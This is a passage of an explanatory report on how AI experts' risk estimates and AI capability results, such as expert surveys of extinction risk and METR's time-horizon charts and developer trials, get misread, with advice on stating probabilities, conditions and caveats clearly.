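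The researchers discarded deleted posts and those with little or no text, then used a language model to label the rest as toxic or not. They counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion. Harsh criticism of an AI company didn't count unless it became insulting. The model's labels matched those of human judges fairly well on a sample of 766 posts.

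| Communities | Posts labelled | Toxic | Main targets of the toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| For AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Against AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| All three kinds together | 64,776 | 30.0% | |
| General AI forums | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

The communities devoted to the dispute were nearly seven times as toxic as the general ones. Supporters' communities had the highest rate of toxicity, but communities on the same side varied so much that the differences between the sides could be due to chance. The opponents' hostility towards people came mainly from their three largest communities, while their smaller ones mostly attacked AI systems and companies.

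Big events drew in more people without making the discussion noticeably nastier. When users posted huge numbers of AI images in the style of the Japanese animators Studio Ghibli in March 2025, posts in the disputing communities rose by 141%, but the share that were toxic barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues measured hostility, but a member can insult the other side without misreading an expert, or misread her without being hostile. Their figures describe the setting in which many people meet experts' words, and they don't show how often anyone misreads them. They also leave out much of the material that matters most for quotations. The researchers labelled only the titles and text of posts, not comments, and they removed posts that consisted of a title and a link, which is how people often share a clip or a headline.

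No one appears to have published a study of how technology forums quote experts. The closest is probably *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025), which deals with AI software projects promoted on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Researchers could study this by choosing interviews with published transcripts and collecting every post that quotes them. For each post, they could grade the expert's definition, the question she was answering and each of her qualifications as complete, partial, missing or contradicted, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for the facts in summaries.

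## How can experts state AI risk so that fewer readers mistake their view?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 38% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. An AI enthusiast and someone who fears catastrophe could each quote the survey correctly in support of opposite views.

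Among the optimistic researchers, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome a chance of 5% or more. So "I'm optimistic about AI" would leave out much of what many of these optimists believed. "It will probably go well, but I see a 5% chance of something like extinction" is only a little longer, and much harder for one camp to claim as support.

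A survey can produce several figures for the probability of disaster. The median answer for an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Some respondents were also asked more directly about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority who gave very high answers pulled the means up.

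In January 2024, headlines mostly reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. They left out disempowerment. Grace warns in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary, because some respondents mentioned other disasters. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey, objecting that some questions told people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. A researcher who doubts this will ever happen could still answer "10%" under that assumption, and readers would then count him among the worried.

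A survey that asked a different question led to the opposite headline. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an international University College London survey that asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% of 3,718 answers named existential risk, and Karanam concluded that extinction stories misrepresent the field. But a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about the misinformation she sees every day. Karanam's 3% is also a share of answers, whereas Grace's 5% is a probability, so the two figures can't be compared.

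### Name the disaster, the deadline and the condition

Newer surveys define the disasters they ask about more carefully, but their definitions differ widely. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts an expert panel made in May and June 2026.

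| Survey | What would count | By when | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | An extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task | In the long run | 5% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, from AI's dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
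| Forecasting Research Institute | AI directly causes more than a tenth of humanity to die within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid (medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |

The largest estimate is about 30 times the smallest, mostly because the experts were forecasting different events. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as "catastrophic" under the definition Saeri and colleagues used. If an expert mentions "a 20% chance of catastrophe" without defining "catastrophe", many readers will probably think of the end of the world.

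An expert who knows which wrong conclusion people will draw from a number should rule it out beside the number. Saeri and colleagues' most quotable result is that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, if companies and governments carry on as they are. A reader might combine these chances. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. But if one disaster would count under many of the headings, it could be closer to 20%. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe, since they never asked about it, but they put the warning in a footnote and the "18 of 24" in the abstract.

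Conditions cause similar trouble. In the Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. An enthusiast who expects the rapid scenario has no business quoting the 2%, though a sceptic who expects the slow one can do so fairly. An expert who gives conditional estimates should therefore add how likely she thinks each condition is. If she agrees with both figures and thinks the rapid scenario is 30% likely and the slow one 70%, her overall estimate is

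0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

Experts also need to state their policy views precisely. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). That majority includes anyone who wants a slightly slower pace as well as anyone who wants a ban. In the 2023 survey, 30% of respondents preferred "somewhat slower" progress and only 5% "much slower", while 39% wanted it faster. The two surveys' questions may have differed too much to show whether researchers changed their minds. A researcher who tells a journalist she would "support slowing down" should add by how much and for whom.

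### Put the number beside the word

Words such as "likely" are a poor way to express a probability. Some readers misread the IPCC's "very likely" as something like 70%, for example. Budescu and his colleagues found that printing the numerical range beside the word each time it appeared brought people's interpretations closer to what the scientists meant. They found the same in a later experiment across 24 countries.

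Experts also disagree about what probability words mean. The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, while Grace and colleagues paired "likely" with 60% to 90% in their answer options. The 62% forecast in the table is therefore "likely" on Grace and colleagues' scale but not on the IPCC's. Stating the number removes this ambiguity.

A headline can repeat an expert's estimate without its deadline. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10%, but the CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, left out the decade. "More than 10%" is also vague, because it fits both someone who thinks the chance is 11% and someone who thinks it is 90%. If he meant about 15%, "about 15% by 2036" would have been harder to shorten.

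Some experts avoid numbers because they don't feel sure enough to give one. In the *FAQ*, Grace answers a related worry that people who say 5% really mean something tiny. In one experiment by other researchers, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this explains her results, since someone whose real guess was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. An expert can guard against the problem by writing "5%, or 1 in 20".

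Experts' answers also depend on how the question is asked. Some of Grace's respondents named the year by which they expected a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task. Others gave the probability for particular years. The first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. An expert can ask herself both questions before an interview. If her answers differ by a factor of two, she should give a range.

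### Ranges, trust and selective reading

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People who saw a numerical range recognised that the figure was uncertain, but their trust in it and its source fell only slightly. Verbal hedges reduced trust more. These results are encouraging for the many experts who fear that a range will make them look ignorant, but the experiments used facts such as unemployment and migration figures. Readers may well react differently to a range as wide as 1% to 50% for human extinction.

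When an expert gives only a range, people decide which values in it are most likely partly to suit their existing beliefs, as Dieckmann and colleagues found. She should therefore say which values she thinks most likely. Three points are usually enough, for example "10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070". Someone can still quote only the first or the last, but her published sentence will show that the quote is partial.

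If an expert has room for only one point from her forecast, the middle one is the safest, provided she includes its probability. In one heading of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts "predict" that AI will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. According to the text below it, the median expert gave this a 50% chance. The 80% is how often the AI would succeed, and the 50% is how confident the expert is. A reader who saw only the heading would mistake a 50% chance for a firm prediction.

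Grace's survey offers a good format for stating a view on the overall effect of AI. Respondents divided 100 points among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". An expert who writes "25% extremely good, 40% good, 20% neutral, 10% bad, 5% extremely bad" describes her view better than the label "optimist" or "doomer" could.

An expert should also say whether an estimate is her own or adjusted for her colleagues' views. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, but he has also given a figure above 50%. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the higher figure his "independent personal assessment". Hinton has explained that the lower one makes allowance for colleagues who are less worried. Both estimates are honest, but someone counting independent opinions needs the unadjusted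 one.

### Consensus messages

A consensus message tells people what share of experts agree on a claim. The best-known example is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Geiger et al., 2024) tested this message on 10,527 people. Beforehand, 72% of them underestimated the consensus, and the average estimate across the whole sample was 12 percentage points too low.

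The message corrected much of that error. The effect size was 0.47, so the average person who read the message gave a higher estimate of the consensus than about 68% of those who hadn't. But people's own belief in climate change barely changed (0.06 to 0.10), worry changed even less (0.05), and support for public action didn't directly increase. Adding that 88% of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis made no difference. The message worked better on people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned to the right, so there was no sign of polarisation.

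These results would disappoint a campaigner, but the test favours consensus messages for an expert who wants readers to know what experts think, because the large effect is the one that matters for that goal. Most participants had degrees and lived in cities, so the samples weren't representative, but the message reached the groups you would expect to resist it.

Kahan doubts that such results would hold outside the laboratory. In the Cultural Cognition Project's summary of his objection, experimenters measure an immediate change after a single message, whereas real audiences hear competing messages for years, in settings that keep reminding them which side they are on. He concludes only that researchers need to test the messages in the field, not that the messages fail. The objection is stronger for AI than for climate, because the competing message may come from a Turing Award winner.

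*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus indirectly increased support for AI research. The messages did so by raising people's estimate of how far scientists agree, which made people more hopeful and more favourable towards AI. Hope mattered more among people who thought scientists work well together, and beliefs mattered more among those who didn't. The messages were about "socially good" uses of AI, so the results show little about how people would respond to a message about risk.

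On risk, the greater problem is that there may be no consensus to report. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. An equal mix of the two would average about 10%, so "Experts put the risk at 10%" would be arithmetically correct but would misstate the view of nearly every participant.

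Quoting a majority can also mislead. Grace's survey supports both "most AI researchers expect good outcomes" (68%) and "most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome" (58%), and either statement alone sounds like a consensus while leaving out the other. The 97% figure for climate scientists doesn't have this problem, because it is the share who accept a single claim. Orchinik and colleagues found that people also use agreement to judge how skilled and how biased scientists are, so readers who later discover the other majority may think less of whoever told them about the first.

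Disagreement among experts is itself worth reporting. Advocates argue on the book's website that disagreement among leading scientists is a sign of an immature field, and that it shouldn't reassure anyone when the field is building ever more powerful machines. They are right that disagreement isn't evidence of low risk, but it isn't evidence of high risk either. An honest statement would be something like "Some experts put the risk near 20%, and others put it far below 1%."

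Large majorities of AI researchers still agree on some points. In Grace's survey, 70% thought society should give more priority to AI safety research, and 86% thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. Someone quoting the 70% figure should add that "safety research" meant any research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, or readers will assume the meaning their own camp prefers.

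### Say which step of the argument you dispute

Two experts can agree that the danger is exaggerated for reasons that suit opposite camps. To find out where such arguments differ, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each argument into its premises and sorted the premises into five kinds. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the pair settled everything else.

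For existential risk, the results were:

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems would stop bad ones. | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually. | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | No large program has ever been free of bugs. | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Extinction would be unacceptable. | 16.6% | 11.1% |
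| Definition | What "control" means | about 5% | about 4% |

Forecasts make up a tenth of the speakers' premises and a quarter of the points that divided them, while facts make up a larger share of the premises than of the dividing points. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligence, agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

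Koçak and colleagues studied long conversations on one podcast, so the proportions may not hold for researchers in general. They also relied on language models to sort the arguments, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked. The adversarial collaboration used a different method and also found that forecasts and causal beliefs mattered more than values.

An expert who says only "I'm not worried about extinction" leaves out the most important premise, the reason they aren't worried. Ten of the optimistic speakers reasoned that there is no credible path to superintelligence any time soon, which would please a sceptic who thinks AI is overhyped. Others reasoned that people design AI and so needn't give it dangerous drives, which would please an enthusiast who expects superintelligence and wants it sooner. The expert can add "because I don't think we're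 close" or "because I think we can control it" to show readers which camp, if either, they agree with.

Definitions and values seldom caused the disagreements about extinction, but they need attention because speakers often leave them out. Across all AI topics, speakers left about 40% of them unstated, compared with 5% of forecasts, perhaps because they seemed too obvious to mention. The podcast's guests could rely on hours of context to fill those gaps, but someone who reads one quoted sentence lacks that context. Definitions mattered more in debates about AI companions, where only about a quarter of the pairs of optimists and pessimists held contradictory conclusions, partly because the speakers had different ideas of what counts as a real relationship.

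### The case for a vague statement

Vagueness can help a statement win broad support. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy. According to the book's website, more than 300 AI scientists signed it.

A more precise statement would have lost many signatories. Suppose 1,000 researchers would sign the short version, and the organisers add a probability, a date, a mechanism and a policy. If 70% of the researchers could accept each addition, and their opinions on the four were unrelated, only about 240 would still sign (1,000 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The vague sentence established that many leading researchers take extinction seriously, which critics had often denied, without implying that they agreed about anything else.

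Readers add the details themselves, however, and may count every signature as a vote for a pause. The statement's political effect is also uncertain. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, call it the most successful effort of its kind at winning attention, but find little sign that it increased public interest in regulation. In their test with 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction had the least. The test did not measure whether people understood the messages correctly, and public worry about extinction has grown since.

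Organisers of a joint statement can keep a broad coalition and still reduce misreading by publishing signatories' own reasons alongside the shared text. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. A hurried reader could easily report this as a call for a pause, but the signatories asked only for the ability to pause. The website prints individual signatories' comments beneath the statement. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government. Laura Weidinger wrote that if AI really will be as transformational as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately. Readers can look up what a particular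 signatory thinks if that person left a comment.

An expert speaking only for herself has no coalition to hold together, so she has much less reason to be vague.

### Rewriting "agents are a decade away"

Suppose a researcher says "agents are a decade away" in October 2025, as Karpathy in effect did, and sceptics start to quote her as saying that AI is a bubble. Her numbers and reasons here are invented. She could have said this instead:

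> "I use 'agent' to mean AI that a company could hire in place of an office worker, with no more supervision than a new employee gets. I don't mean the coding tools I use every day, which are already very good. As of October 2025, I put the chance that someone builds such an agent at 10% by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2050. People I meet at AI companies mostly say two or three years, and the sceptics I read say several decades or never. The main obstacle is that today's models don't keep learning on the job. You can't tell from this forecast whether AI companies are overvalued, and it doesn't mean we have plenty of time to prepare."

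The definition comes first because much of the confusion over Karpathy's interview came from the word "agent". The second sentence limits the scope for the same reason. The date is there because people will keep quoting her after the tools have changed.

The revised statement replaces "a decade" with three probabilities, so readers don't have to guess whether the expert meant "in ten years" or "not for at least ten years". It gives the baseline in years rather than with a word like "pessimistic". Her reason is a causal premise that other researchers can dispute. If a company releases a model that does keep learning on the job, readers will know that she should move her forecast earlier.

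The last sentence was the hardest to get right. "I'm not saying AI is a bubble" would have been natural, but enthusiasts could quote it as a denial, when she has no opinion on whether there is a bubble. Saying that the forecast doesn't settle the question gives neither side a line to quote. The second half of the sentence addresses people at the other end of the debate, who may fear that policymakers will hear "a decade" and relax.

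The new version is more than 100 words long, while the original was five, so few people will read all of it and a headline writer will cut it. She should therefore write the short version herself: "There's an even chance that AI can do an office worker's whole job by 2035." This drops the baseline and the reason but keeps the definition, the probability and the date. A sceptic can still quote it against someone who promises such agents next year, and a worried reader can reply that 2035 is alarmingly soon. Both would be using her forecast to support their own conclusions, which is fair as long as they don't present those conclusions as hers.

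## How can AI capability results be reported so that fewer readers mistake them?

A capability result records what an AI system did on a test, so researchers can state it more exactly than a forecast of risk. Readers still mistake such results, usually by applying them to tasks the researchers never tested. For example, the testing organisation METR published a chart of time horizons that some readers took as proof that AI would soon do everything, and a trial of coding tools that others took as proof that AI didn't work.

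### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They gathered about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically.

METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task (the square root of 1 × 4). Like new hires, these people knew nothing about the project beforehand, so someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

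An AI agent then attempts every task, six times each in METR's current procedure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% success on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For an invented agent with h = 2 hours and b = 1, the curve gives:

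| Time the task takes a skilled person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 13 minutes | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

An enthusiast could truthfully say that this agent does two-hour tasks, and a sceptic that nobody should trust it with more than 13 minutes of work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a 2025 paper on METR's data, also notes the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require around 300 very different tasks of each length, with almost no mistakes in the tasks themselves.

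According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it had about a 50% chance of succeeding on tasks of that length. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks GPT-5 always completes can rely on it for those tasks much more than the 50% figure suggests.

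The name "time horizon" can also mislead readers because it sounds like the time an AI can work alone. It measures how long the tasks an AI can do would take a person. Agents usually finish those tasks several times faster than people do.

### What people took the chart to show

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model, and found that AI models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it from 110 minutes would take six or seven doublings. They concluded that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, "if these results generalize to real-world software tasks".

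Many readers dropped the condition and the word "software". The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) described the chart as a Rorschach test. Techno-optimists thought it showed that artificial general intelligence was close, while people worried about AI safety thought it showed an approaching apocalypse. Some chief executives changed their companies' strategies because AI might one day replace whole departments.

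Each group added a premise that may be true but that the chart doesn't support. The optimists assumed that progress on software would carry over to other work. Those who predicted an apocalypse also had to assume that people will lose control of very capable agents. The executives assumed that jobs consist of tasks like METR's. METR has explained that most don't, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

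In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called METR's graph of the length of tasks AI can complete "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways, as quoted by the writer Derek Thompson. Later that month Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of the tasks was doubling, which doesn't mean that AI was getting twice as good.

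In January, one of the original paper's main authors had published a note on METR's site about the chart's limits. He thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

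He also explained that horizons differ between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and using a computer screen, partly because the models see poorly. Doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work people can hand over, since an agent that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways. He still stood by the long-run trend, which he considered more important than any one model's number.

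### Faults in the method itself

Some critics think the chart is flawed even when people read it correctly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* attacks both the benchmark and the many posts that share the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace office workers. Other critics have tested particular steps in the calculation.

One weakness in METR's method is its human task times, which count only successful attempts and are estimated instead of measured for some of the longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, so on this point METR may have understated what AI can do. If the human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time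 always changed by less than 10%.

Another weak step is the curve, which treats equal multiples of human time as equal steps in difficulty. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is another reason why a time horizon twice as long doesn't mean an AI system is twice as good.

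The choice of tasks matters most to anyone who wants to know what AI can do at work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how well agents did on tasks the company's researchers gave them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that they completed, without help, 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents did well at checking training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks that involved running models efficiently.

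Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's figures with an extrapolation of METR's chart. The extrapolation implied that by September the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks lasting 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes. OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of the tasks lasting a few hours, but they were reliable only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes or less.

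The gap is real, but METR's measurements account for only part of it. Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on a different index into METR's units. In November METR measured a horizon of about 27 hours at a 50% success rate, so its horizon at 80% must be shorter. Naam acknowledged that METR understood the difference between benchmarks and real work, and he didn't blame the people who made the charts. His title mentions neither point, so someone who sees only the title could easily conclude that METR had miscalculated.

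### METR's figures for November 2026

METR has had to keep replacing its tasks because models become too capable for them. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, which temporarily narrowed the confidence intervals. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, said she didn't take the exact number literally. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

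A measurement with a wide interval can still be useful. In January, Cotra's middle forecast for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In March she decided this was too low, largely because of that imprecise 12-hour estimate, and by November METR had measured a horizon of more than 24 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present that measurement in METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They used new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check, and found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that gives tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

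The full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Long tasks are expensive to create and time, and much of what matters in research has no answer that a computer can check. METR therefore added tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on such tasks too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

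METR published both the 27-hour figure, which an enthusiast can quote, and the useless test designs, which a sceptic can quote. Newsroom America reported the rejected designs alongside the continuing gains on tasks that a computer can check. But it also wrote that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, when Kwa and colleagues' headline figure was seven months.

### The trial of coding tools

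In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial of AI tools. Sixteen experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them faster.

METR (2025) later explained how carefully it worded the chart of this result. Staff expected many people to see only the chart and to draw their own conclusion if it didn't state one. They considered the title "Developers Overestimate Speedup" because that finding had stronger statistical support and seemed more likely to hold in other settings. They decided against it because the slowdown was a real, measured effect in tension with METR's own chart of time horizons, and playing it down would have misrepresented the evidence. They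 put the slowdown in the title and added as much context as they could, including the developers' experience, the size of the projects and the number of people and tasks.

METR also said that it did not claim these developers or projects were typical, and that the trial was not evidence that AI fails to speed up many or most developers. In a progress report, METR (2025) called the result "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in a specific relevant setting".

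Many people cited the trial as a general verdict on AI coding tools anyway. The trial doesn't contradict the time-horizon chart, because the two studies compared AI with people in very different positions. For the chart, METR timed people who were new to a small, well-defined task. The developers in the trial were working on projects they already knew well, where they had the greatest advantage over a newcomer, human or AI.

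In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, and METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, later | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

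Both new intervals include zero change. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

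Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI doesn't help with seven of them, but cuts the other three to an hour each. AI would reduce his total from 100 hours to 73, but if he keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find that it saves him nothing. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the time AI saves are probably too low.

Some people then misread the new data in the opposite direction. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post from April, explains that METR had not found the "18% productivity boost" that posts were claiming. That number came from ten people, and the interval included a slowdown. The 18% was also time saved per task, which would correspond to a 22% gain in productivity (1 ÷ 0.82).

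### Two opposite headlines from one test

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether models can answer easy questions every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. The researchers wrote 136 such questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all. They kept a question only if at least three out of four people got it right.

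They then scored 18 models in several ways. These are the results for the best five:

| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| At least one right answer in 16 tries (four at each version of a question) | 100% |
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| A right answer on all 16 tries | 85.8% on average |

"The best AI models get 97% of easy questions right" and "The best AI models can't reliably pass a test of easy questions" are both fair headlines. The human volunteers got only 90.8%, which could support a third headline, but they answered one version of each question once, so nobody knows how they would have done on all 16 tries.

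The models' errors were concentrated on particular questions, but readers can easily mistake the 85.8% for a sign of random slips. If a model had an independent 97% chance of answering correctly on every try, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16), and the models did much better than that. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. As with GPT-5 on METR's tasks, a user can learn which kinds of question to avoid.

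The 85.8% also doesn't measure how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues used a question only if at least one of a group of somewhat older models had got it wrong, and only if failing it would look absurd. That's a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means the test has more questions that trip models up than everyday use does.

### Which practices have evidence behind them?

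METR's caveats didn't prevent misreading, and nobody can say whether they reduced it, because METR has described its reasoning and the reactions it saw but has not reported a comparison of readers who had the caveats with readers who didn't. In August 2025, METR wrote that many people had understood the time-horizon paper to be about all tasks, although the paper discussed its limits at length, and that it wished its blog post had been clearer. Coast FM still used the phrase "twice as good" the month after the January 2026 note.

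Reporting the confidence interval is the most tested practice, though the tests covered subjects such as unemployment. Giving a numerical range reduces trust in the source only slightly, but people to some extent choose the values in it that suit them. For Claude Opus 4.5, an enthusiast could have quoted the upper bound of 20 hours and a sceptic the lower bound of 2, so the central estimate should always appear with the range.

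The case for the other practices rests on reasoning from examples like these. A time horizon should appear with its reliability threshold because the same agent can have a horizon of two hours at one threshold and 13 minutes at another. A commenter on *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a post in Gary Marcus's newsletter, pointed out that an agent that succeeds half the time is transformative for a researcher who checks its work but a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers. Reporting the best and worst scores together, as Kelly and colleagues did, gives each user the figure they need.

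The range of tasks should be included too, since METR's readers missed that limit most often. Its placement probably matters as much as its inclusion. A list of what a result doesn't show helps a careful journalist, but it is lost when someone posts a screenshot of the chart. So it makes sense that METR put the context in the chart's title, even though people still overgeneralised the trial.

Researchers could also lead with their sturdiest result. For time horizons this is the rate of doubling, which barely changed when ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions, yet news stories often focus on the latest model's number. When they do report that number, a version for the general public could be:

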